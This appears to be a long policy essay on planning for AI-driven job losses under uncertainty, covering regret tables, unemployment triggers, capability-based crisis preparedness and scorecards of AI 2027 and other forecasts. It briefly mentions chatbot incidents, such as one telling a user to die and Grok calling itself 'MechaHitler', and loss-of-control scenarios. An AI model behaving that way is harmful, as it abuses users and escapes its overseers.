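Suppose officials plan to pay for a one-year course in digital skills for anyone who loses an office job. The plan works best in Augmented Growth, where new jobs appear and people stay involved in most tasks. It is adequate in Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, though many who retrained would still have to accept lower pay. In Open Frontier, officials would need far more places on the course. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work and displaces a large share of office workers, so many people would train for work that no longer exists. In Take-Off, the new roles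 depend on manual skill, physical presence or human connection, which a digital course doesn't teach.

The plan therefore depends on there being office jobs for people who retrain. Officials could also let people spend the money on courses in care or construction, which costs little and helps in every scenario. They could add income support for people who find no work, which is expensive and matters mostly in the two harshest scenarios. This exercise doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely those scenarios are. In December 2023, Korinek urged policymakers to do the same on a larger scale by stress-testing their economic and financial policies in each of his three AGI scenarios and reforming any that would fail.

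Backcasting starts from a future the government wants and works back to the present. Suppose the aim is that, from the end of 2030, anyone who loses a job receives a first payment within two weeks. If the payment system needs a year to build and a year of trials, officials must sign the contract by the end of 2028. Public bodies often take one to two years to buy a large IT system, so the purchase has to begin in 2027 at the latest, even if AI has displaced hardly anyone by then.

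The Government Office for Science also asks officials to separate what Britain controls, such as its benefit system, from what it can only influence, such as who owns the leading AI companies. Agreeing on the desired future may be harder still. The Office prompts officials to pick the future that would best suit the country or their own objective, and the two can differ. For example, an official whose only target is productivity might like the Transformation Economy scenario.

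Shock testing covers three kinds of surprise. A policy that officials expect to work may fail, for instance if nobody can check a general-purpose AI system across all its possible uses. A trend may stop, so that the big technology companies no longer catch up quickly when a rival gets ahead. Or an unexpected event may occur, such as worldwide support for safety standards. The guidance sensibly uses this welcome example, because departments can be unprepared for good news too. Officials then ask whether the shock makes some scenarios more likely, and what they could arrange now to cope with it.

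### Many futures, one plan

Five scenarios may not include the combination of conditions that would make a plan fail. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to test plans against many more. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). People with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the options, the uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. Analysts then run one proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different mix of assumptions. They look for the few conditions common to the futures in which the plan misses its goals. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.

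This method ends with the scenario, which describes what would make the plan fail. RAND used it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. Managers who could not agree on a climate forecast could still discuss how much they would pay to protect against that combination.

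A government could do something similar with the economic model from Korinek and colleagues. The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios change all six main inputs together, from mild to severe. Three settings for each input would allow 3^6 = 729 futures, including the three published ones. In some of the others, AI spreads slowly but nearly always replaces the worker, while in others it spreads widely and new tasks keep pace. A ministry could test its unemployment fund against all 729, record where the money runs out, and learn which inputs matter most.

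The search covers only futures that the model can produce. This model cannot produce a spiral in which falling spending leads to further layoffs, so a fund that survived all 729 futures could still fail in an ordinary slump. Analysts can reduce this problem by using several models, but under deep uncertainty they may not know which ones to include.

### A table of regrets

With only a few options and scenarios, a government can do the comparison by hand. Suppose it could respond to job losses from AI by waiting, by starting a large programme now, or by preparing a programme (passing the law and building the payment system) and expanding it only when a trigger is reached. The costs below are invented, in billions of pounds, and include harm to people whom the government fails to help. The figures in brackets are regrets, which show how much more each option costs than the cheapest one in the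 same scenario.

| Option | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 200 (140) | 140 |
| Large programme now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Prepared programme with a trigger | 5 (5) | 20 (0) | 80 (20) | 20 |

In the extreme scenario, the large programme is the best option and costs 60. Waiting costs 200, so a government that waited has a regret of 140. The prepared programme is the best option only in the substantial scenario, but its regret is never more than 20. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small would therefore choose the prepared programme. Shell's phantom scenarios were a rough version of the same exercise.

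Under this rule, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, emergency controls on the whole economy, which would cost 90, 70 and 40. Its largest regret is 90, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it lowers the best cost in the extreme scenario from 60 to 40, which raises the prepared programme's largest regret to 40. The large programme's largest regret stays at 30, so it becomes the choice. It is therefore safer to use the table to find out what the choice depends on than to use it to make the choice.

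### What probabilities add

Now suppose that only the modest and extreme scenarios are possible, and call the chance of the extreme one *p*. The expected costs are:

Large programme: 30(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 30 + 30*p*

Prepared programme: 5(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 5 + 75*p*

Waiting: 200*p*

The large programme becomes cheaper than the prepared one when 45*p* is more than 25, or when *p* is above about 56 per cent. Waiting is cheapest only when *p* is below 4 per cent. A minister who puts the extreme scenario at 10 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent should therefore make the same choice, and they don't need to agree on the probability first.

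If the modest scenario is impossible and only the substantial and extreme ones remain, the large programme becomes cheaper once the extreme scenario is more than a third likely. The choice of programme therefore depends heavily on whether a modest outcome is still believable. That may be the question to debate, and evidence on it would be worth paying for.

### Preparing too early and preparing too late

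The table includes a common argument for acting soon, that preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the government prepares early and transformative AI arrives in 2050, it will have bought expertise and testing capacity sooner than it needed to, but both are useful anyway.

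On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research they discourage. The argument for these measures can also justify almost any expense, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

Both sides are making claims about the size of the costs. If the large programme cost 150 in the modest scenario instead of 30, its largest regret would be greater than that of waiting. Anyone who argues from unequal costs should estimate the cost of being early as carefully as the cost of being late.

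Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, trend tracking, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only under certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI advances quickly, or a wait-and-see approach to the workforce if it doesn't. The researchers want governments to state their timeline assumptions openly and review them as evidence arrives.

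They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests before its release. Help for workers can wait until AI affects the labour market, as long as the benefit systems and training places already exist. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline.

That last recommendation seems too strong. A doctoral programme that starts in 2027 will produce its first researchers around 2031. If AI does most AI research by then, the country will have trained them for a job that has largely changed.

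### Setting a trigger

The prepared programme is the best option in the table only if its trigger works. A usable trigger needs a measure, a level, a source for the data, someone who must act, and a deadline.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Disruption to jobs | Unemployment among people whose last job was in an office, professional or sales occupation |
| Level | A serious rise | A three-month average at least one percentage point above the 2025 average |
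| Source | The latest data | The national statistics office's monthly survey |
| Who acts | The government | The employment minister, under a law already in force |
| How quickly | Promptly | First payments within 60 days of the figure's publication |

Scenarios can help planners choose the threshold. In the American economic model, this group's unemployment barely changes in the modest scenario, rises by about one and a half percentage points by 2030 in the substantial one, and rises by 15 points in the extreme one. A threshold of one point therefore separates the modest scenario from the other two. An ordinary recession would also trigger the response, but that does little harm if the response is temporary income support, which people need in a recession too. A permanent new tax would need stronger evidence.

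The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the overall unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and governments already measure it regularly. Its three tiers are set at about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above historical peaks. The company published its economic scenarios three months later, and they do not fit these tiers well. In the substantial scenario, overall unemployment is below 5 per cent in 2030, so the second tier would never begin, although nearly 4 per cent of knowledge jobs have gone. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9 per cent, which is above the American peak of 1982 but below those of 2020 and 1933. It is therefore unclear whether the company's most severe scenario belongs in the middle tier or the top one.

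Anthropic also recommends watching other figures, including wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, because people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. But the framework sets no levels for these figures.

Existing triggers have had other problems. Since 1970 an American programme has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. As Anthropic points out, the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Many states also had old computer systems, which a faster trigger would not have fixed. During the pandemic, these states took months to put extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

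Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that start a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. They prefer to use triggers such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research, to start a reassessment. Their caution makes sense for AI capabilities but is less convincing for unemployment, because unemployment is much easier to agree on and people who have just lost their jobs cannot wait for a review.

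### How real policy sets compare

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) grouped nine policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. Most came from outside economists and policy researchers, and the company did not endorse them all. Ideas for nearly every scenario included grants to employers who train staff and faster permits for data centres and power lines. One proposal for moderate disruption was a programme for workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year. Ideas for rapid change included public investment funds that own part of the AI industry.

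The $700 million programme can easily be tested against the extreme economic scenario, in which unemployment rises by about 8 per cent of the workforce, or roughly 13 million Americans. The programme would have about $50 a year for each of them. Its designers, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, planned for it to grow as more workers lost their jobs, but it would have to grow several hundredfold to replace even a modest part of a salary.

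The 2026 framework contains Anthropic's own recommendations. The first tier includes wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The second expands unemployment insurance. The third is for a scenario in which a large share of the workforce needs a lasting replacement for wages. Anthropic lists possible policies for it, such as a basic income, but does not yet advocate any.

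The tiers differ in kind as well as in size. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human work falls permanently, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff are a likely example. They could save good jobs through two bad years, but if demand never recovers, they would mostly delay the search for another source of income.

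Some policies may also need to start early. The framework would give Americans investment accounts in the first tier, before they need them, because the money takes years to grow. At an assumed return of 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,650 after 20. The accounts might help a good deal if AI transforms the economy in the 2040s, but they would hardly help anyone who loses a job in 2030, as the company acknowledges.

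In their essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas judge each of their 11 policies by how well it holds up across scenarios, how it affects welfare and people's control over their lives, and how practical it is. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies, in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax.

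A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 cents per dollar, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop at earnings of $24,000. The policy needs no special trigger, and nobody has to prove that AI took a particular job. Spending rises automatically with the number of people who lose work, so the policy costs little extra if few do.

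Paying for the benefits is harder. In the extreme economic scenario, total wages are about what they would have been without AI, but claims rise steeply, so a government that relied on taxing wages would run short. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine the effects on the American government's debt, using scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital in different ways. They conclude that policies that work well in different scenarios would be especially valuable. Those policies have to include taxes as well as benefits.

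In the Google DeepMind paper, an automated system of several software agents assessed the policies. Researchers can easily rerun such a system when their assumptions change. But no economy has yet run without human labour, so researchers can't check the system's judgements about one, or a human panel's, against experience.

### Planning for abilities instead of events

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* bases emergency planning on what a government must be able to do, whichever crisis comes. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms. Rapid mass testing would have been useful against influenza or such a virus.

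The study collected scenarios of four kinds: biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each kind, three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, give eight combinations. The study defined each capability as an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, it assessed whether the capability applied, whether a government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. It also rated how well the capability would work and what harm it might do to others.

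With these ratings, a government can rank capabilities by its own priorities. It might favour those that help in many futures without backfiring, or those that nothing can replace in the worst cases. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules the researchers tried. If that result held up, ministers could start on these two capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept. However, the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so it demonstrates the method but is weak evidence for the right ranking.

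### Robust actions can be too weak

Actions that help a little in every scenario may not be enough when things go very badly. When the researchers in the pilot counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing AI systems in use qualified in 32 per cent. A government that chose only broadly useful actions could end up with well-coordinated institutions but no legal power to shut down an AI system.

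To address this, the researchers propose also funding some inexpensive protection against the worst cases. In the pilot, only a few capabilities were needed solely for those cases, and all involved containing AI models, their deployment, computing power and infrastructure. Much of the early work is legal drafting.

Partial preparation may achieve very little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with 11 of them might do little better than one with none. There may be no plan that does acceptably well in every scenario, in which case ministers should know which future their plan does not cover.

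Job losses raise the same problem. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may fail if AI can replace people across most of the economy. In that case, it would support rules that slow how quickly firms replace staff, provided the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

### Triggers can come too late

The trigger in the example needs up to three months of data and allows 60 days for payment, so about five months could pass between the first heavy layoffs and the first payments. In the extreme economic scenario, knowledge workers' unemployment rate would rise by more than 1.5 percentage points in an average five-month period, and by more than that average if job losses were concentrated in those months.

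If change is so fast that no trigger can work, the prepared programme is not a real option, and the government has to choose between waiting and the large programme. Using the invented costs, and with only the modest and extreme scenarios possible, the large programme is then cheaper once the extreme scenario is more than about 18 per cent likely, instead of 56 per cent. People who doubt that triggers will work in time therefore have a reason to spend much more now, even if they think the extreme scenario is fairly unlikely.

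Earlier warning signs, such as a collapse in advertisements for entry-level jobs, would help but would also produce more false alarms. They therefore suit steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as hiring extra staff to process claims. A government can also set a date by which it will expand the programme unless ministers decide otherwise, so that a missing or disputed statistic cannot delay the expansion for ever.

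### Who wrote the scenarios

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sell AI and would pay some of the taxes they discuss. In 2025, Anthropic listed taxes on computing power and on AI-generated text among the ideas for moderate disruption, and said they deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. In the 2026 framework, similar taxes appear only in the top tier, among policies that the company is not ready to advocate. There may be good reasons for this, since the earlier list was of other people's ideas and Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share. But if the taxes are introduced only once unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, they may never be introduced.

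Government officials also have interests that can influence which scenarios they include. If an official who wants the large programme leaves the modest scenario out of the regret table, the largest regret becomes 10 for the large programme and 20 for the prepared programme. The large programme then comes out best, although none of the costs has changed. An official who wants to spend nothing could similarly get the result they want by including only the modest scenario.

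Policy proposals from outside the AI companies are a useful check on the companies' own. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts its proposals into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, so slowing things down is an option from the start, not only once unemployment reaches 10 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying help. Think tanks have their own commitments too, but readers can test anyone's table by removing one scenario at a time and checking whether the preferred policy still ranks first.

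## Checking scenarios against what happens

AI 2027 has been public for 20 months and the UK's current scenarios for nearly six months, so people can now check both against events, though in different ways. The AI Futures Project put dates on its story and gave "predictive accuracy" as its goal, so it is fair to score the story as a forecast. The UK scenarios and Anthropic's economic scenarios came without odds, so a set isn't wrong just because one of its scenarios doesn't happen. For these sets, it is more useful to ask which scenarios the evidence has made more likely.

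### How fast events are moving through AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with that of the story. Suppose the story has AI reaching a certain level 8 months after publication, but in reality it takes 12. The score is 8/12, or 0.67, so the world is moving at two thirds of the story's speed. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and a score of 2 means they are moving twice as fast as in the story.

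In February 2026 the group estimated that, across its measurable predictions, overall progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though individual results varied a great deal.

| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of solving real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
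| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best software score was already 72 per cent when the group made its prediction, so it rose by only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. The valuation came about six months after publication instead of two or three, roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

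A forecast can get two different scores on the same measure. METR's estimate of the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model. But the graph the group published with AI 2027 contained an error and showed a faster path. Compared with that graph, the estimate was rising at 0.66 times the predicted pace. The fairer score for the published forecast is 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the graph. The 1.04 figure is a better guide to whether the underlying model was sound.

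The research speed-up, meaning how much AI accelerates its own development, scored badly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was when the story began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story began with AI making research 1.3 times as fast and reached 1.5 after eight months. If the true starting figure was 1.1 and it has since risen to 1.3, the speed-up has grown by the predicted amount. But it has only just reached the story's starting point, so the pace score is zero, and a reader who saw only the score would think that nothing had happened.

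### What the average leaves out

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 results is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The AI Futures Project did not want computing power to count for nearly half of the result, so it averaged within each category first. This gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The choice is reasonable, and it lowered the score of the group's own forecast.

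In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again, got a range of 70 to 90 per cent, and used 75 per cent in its calculations. That increase doesn't show that AI sped up between February and August, because the group had also changed which predictions it counted. Removing the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on software, would raise the average, while removing predictions about computing power for late 2025 would probably lower it. Old predictions do become less informative about the present, but two grades are comparable only if they cover the same predictions.

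The biggest error in August was about public attention. The group had predicted a rise in a survey measure of how much AI matters to the public, but the measure didn't rise. The group thinks AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. It may have, but forecasters could excuse almost any miss by changing the measure afterwards. A better reason for leaving this result out of the average is that AI research doesn't slow down when the public is thinking about something else. The miss should count against AI 2027 as a description of society but have little effect on estimates of when AI will reach a given level.

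A single pace also hides anything ahead of schedule. By September 2026 the highest-earning AI company had annualised revenue of about $65 billion. AI 2027 gave $55 billion for the end of the year, so the pace for revenue was at least 1.2.

The early part of the story was also the easiest to get right. In April 2025 it was sensible to predict coding agents that impress people but make mistakes, and many people who reject the rest of AI 2027 would have predicted them too. The AI Futures Project concedes that one of its accurate passages, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true at publication. The most disputed claims concern 2027, when AI takes over AI research in the scenario. The group expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether this would begin in 2027.

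### Authors who mark their own work

Grading a prediction takes judgement, especially when the prediction is in words. AI 2027 said that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the prediction had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, but the Grok incident was only partly prompted. AI 2027's own grading listed it as a potential counterexample and left the matter open, though a critic might have counted it as a clear miss.

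The authors also chose the measures, estimated the research speed-up themselves and decided which old predictions to drop. They published a spreadsheet of their results, which lets others check the work, but few people will.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable than theirs. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as roughly one month behind. The end of August was five months after the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 0.83 times the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen more than six months late.

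### Ahead of the story after all?

One of the weakest measures became one of the strongest in November 2026, after METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario was then 19 months old, so this is about 24/19, or 1.26, times the scenario's pace.

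The new figure of 1.7 is for overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the speed-up of 1.9 that AI 2027 gave for the end of 2026. The 1.9 leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of progress. If AI does not speed up that growth, methods would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and 2.4 is the number to compare with 1.9.

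This also counts against the group's more recent forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 per cent. AI 2027, which the group had been treating as too fast, did better on this measure than the group's later model.

The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can't check all of the evidence behind it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

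Evidence from inside two other companies points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. One estimate based on METR's measure is that the leading model of September 2026 can complete tasks 26.7 hours long with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about nine. He also finds that task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times those recorded in either company.

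Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Benchmarks tend to use work that a computer can mark, while employees bring AI unclear requests and half-finished projects. Naam also addresses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals and that some of the tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible.

AI 2027 used METR's measure to predict task length, so that prediction should be scored with the same measure. The companies' records are more useful for judging whether the rest of the story will follow, because AI has to cope with messy work before it can replace a research team. On the available evidence, acceleration at one company is ahead of AI 2027's schedule, while the length of everyday tasks at two others is very far behind it. An average of these results would not describe any of the three companies.

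### Other scorecards

*Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in June 2024. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives verdicts on eight of its claims rather than a pace of progress. Three were on track: AI's performance on office work, the growth in computing power and better algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded the prediction. One claim, that freely downloadable models would fade, was wrong because they were only three to six months behind the best private ones. AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AGI project were still open, and it was too early to grade an intelligence explosion or superintelligence.

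Verdicts are easy to understand, but they depend on how the grader reads the original. Aschenbrenner might have meant only that the very best models would stay private, which was true. The scorecard uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024. One commenter thought the claim was a miss, but not a clear one. The scorecard also says in advance that it would reopen the claim if downloadable models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row, which makes it harder to change the standard later. It discloses that its author runs a website based on it, and that Anthropic's model Claude did much of the research and drafting.

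One part of the scorecard went out of date almost immediately. Based on reports from the spring, it put AI revenue well below the essay's rough figure of $100 billion a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that figure, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Because evidence can change this quickly, each grade should include the date of the evidence behind it.

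Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting very capable AI soon. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. The forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent, against an actual score of 80.9) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62, against 82).

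The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on such effects to extrapolate from. The AI Futures Project helped to write the review, so the review is not an independent check on that group's worldview.

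In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

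This helps explain why AI 2027 could be behind schedule and still, in Todd's view, be one of the most accurate forecasts. A scenario that unfolds at 75 per cent of its planned speed is closer than an estimate that looks 28 years too late. But the forecasts aren't hundreds of independent tests, because one surprise, that progress stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, could have made most of them underestimate the speed of progress. Their shared error is a good reason to include faster futures in a scenario set, but it doesn't prove that forecasters will underestimate progress next time.

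Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects by now on GDP or employment, which matter a great deal to governments, and Todd reports that it has had none. People could easily take this as evidence that AI will never have such effects, so we should work out how much it shows.

### Why calm figures can mean so little

A signpost helps to distinguish between two scenarios only if its reading is more likely in one than in the other. The calculation multiplies the old odds by a ratio of likelihoods:

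New odds = old odds × (chance of the reading in one scenario ÷ its chance in the other)

Suppose a minister considers only Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios, and thinks the modest one is four times as likely. The chance of the extreme scenario is then 20 per cent. The job figures for 2026 turn out to be calm. She thinks there was a 95 per cent chance of this in the modest scenario and an 85 per cent chance in the extreme one. The two chances are close because both scenarios start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Her new odds are:

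4 × 0.95/0.85 ≈ 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 against the extreme scenario give it a chance of about 18 per cent. A year of reassuring figures should therefore lower her estimate by only two percentage points.

Equally calm figures in 2028 would be much stronger evidence. By then the extreme scenario should have caused visible job losses, so the chances might be 0.9 and 0.2:

4 × 0.9/0.2 = 18

The chance of the extreme scenario would fall to about 5 per cent. These likelihoods are illustrative, but the minister can write down her own before the figures come out, which makes the figures harder to explain away.

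Alarming job figures in 2026 would have mattered far more than calm ones. On the same assumptions, such figures had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the modest scenario and a 15 per cent chance in the extreme one, so seeing them would have raised the chance of the extreme scenario to 43 per cent. The minister should therefore keep checking the figures but take little comfort from calm ones for now.

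### Reading the late-2026 figures

Hiring is probably the best place to look for an early effect of AI. In the evidence for its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science reports that hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and jobs exposed to AI, but says there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause.

The slowdown in hiring young people does little to separate the scenarios, even if AI is the cause. Slow Burn, the UK future with the fewest job losses, still includes some cuts in hiring. Suppose such a slowdown has a 70 per cent chance in Anthropic's modest scenario and a 90 per cent chance in the extreme one. Seeing it would raise the chance of the extreme scenario from 20 to about 24 per cent.

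The American economic model can also miss some of these people. It reports unemployment separately for knowledge workers and everyone else, and official statistics usually sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job would not appear among unemployed knowledge workers. Unemployment among experienced office staff could therefore stay steady while beginners have great difficulty finding work. To detect this, an agency should also track how many people find work within a year of leaving education.

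Output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. It is not comparable with the model's productivity gains of 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. The bureau's figure covers one year's growth from every cause, including extra machines, whereas the model's figures are the total difference that AI makes by 2030, excluding the effect of extra machines.

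Spread over three and a half years, the modest gain is 0.2 percentage points a year, far too small to see in quarterly data. The extreme scenario would eventually be obvious, because with GDP about a third higher and about 8 per cent fewer people in work, output per worker would grow more than 10 percentage points a year faster than usual. Another two years of ordinary productivity growth would be good evidence against that scenario, but one ordinary year at its very start is not.

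Labour's share of income is the easiest figure to misread. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American income in the third quarter of 2026. That year was on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. In the economic model, labour's share starts at 60 per cent and falls to 45 per cent in the extreme scenario, so a careless reader might wrongly conclude that two thirds of the fall had already happened.

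Most of that difference probably comes from definitions, because the lower figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Comparing changes is safer than comparing levels. The share falls by an average of more than four points a year in the extreme scenario and by less than a fifth of a point a year in the modest one. A record low after a long, slow decline fits the modest scenario well enough, but it would also fit the first months of the extreme one.

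Figures on AI use cause the same problem. Todd says 5.7 per cent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, while Korinek and colleagues' model starts with 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. Anyone who compared Todd's figure with the modest scenario's 4 per cent for 2030 would conclude that the scenario was already wrong when it began.

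It would also be a mistake to multiply the ratios for all these readings together as if the readings were independent, because a recession or a change in interest rates can affect hiring, unemployment and productivity at once. Taken together, the late-2026 figures are what most people would expect in the first months of any of Anthropic's three scenarios. They rule out a sudden collapse in employment in 2026 but barely change the minister's estimate for 2030.

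### Signposts that wear out

Since the effects on jobs come late, planners might prefer to watch AI's capabilities, which change first. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's own tests that these capabilities have become harder to track. A test stops being useful once the best models pass nearly all of it, and tasks that would take a person weeks are slow and expensive to check.

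An unreliable measure is much weaker evidence than a good one. Suppose a high reading has a 50 per cent chance in a fast scenario and a 5 per cent chance in a slow one, and so favours the fast scenario by 10 to 1. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the test would give a high reading whatever was happening, the chances become 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, and the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. For the same reason, METR's estimate for Anthropic should have less influence on a reader who doubts that anyone can measure such an acceleration well.

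A signpost can also disappear. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models could persuade people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question never had an answer. Planners can guard against this by choosing several measures for each scenario, including some that no AI company controls.

### What the UK revision reveals

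Outsiders can also test a scenario set when it is revised, by comparing the new version with the old one and asking why each part changed. The Government Office for Science revised its set in June 2026 after about three years.

| Change | Main reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints, with far more capable AI | AI had already advanced a great deal since 2023 | Evidence, along with a new name |
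| Job losses got a scale of their own | Peer reviewers' comments | Clearer analysis |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge became one scenario | Their stories overlapped | Presentation |
| Augmented Growth joined the set | A more balanced picture of risks and opportunities | Presentation |
| "Safety" became "Security" and "Geopolitics" became "Global cooperation" | Clearer titles | Presentation |

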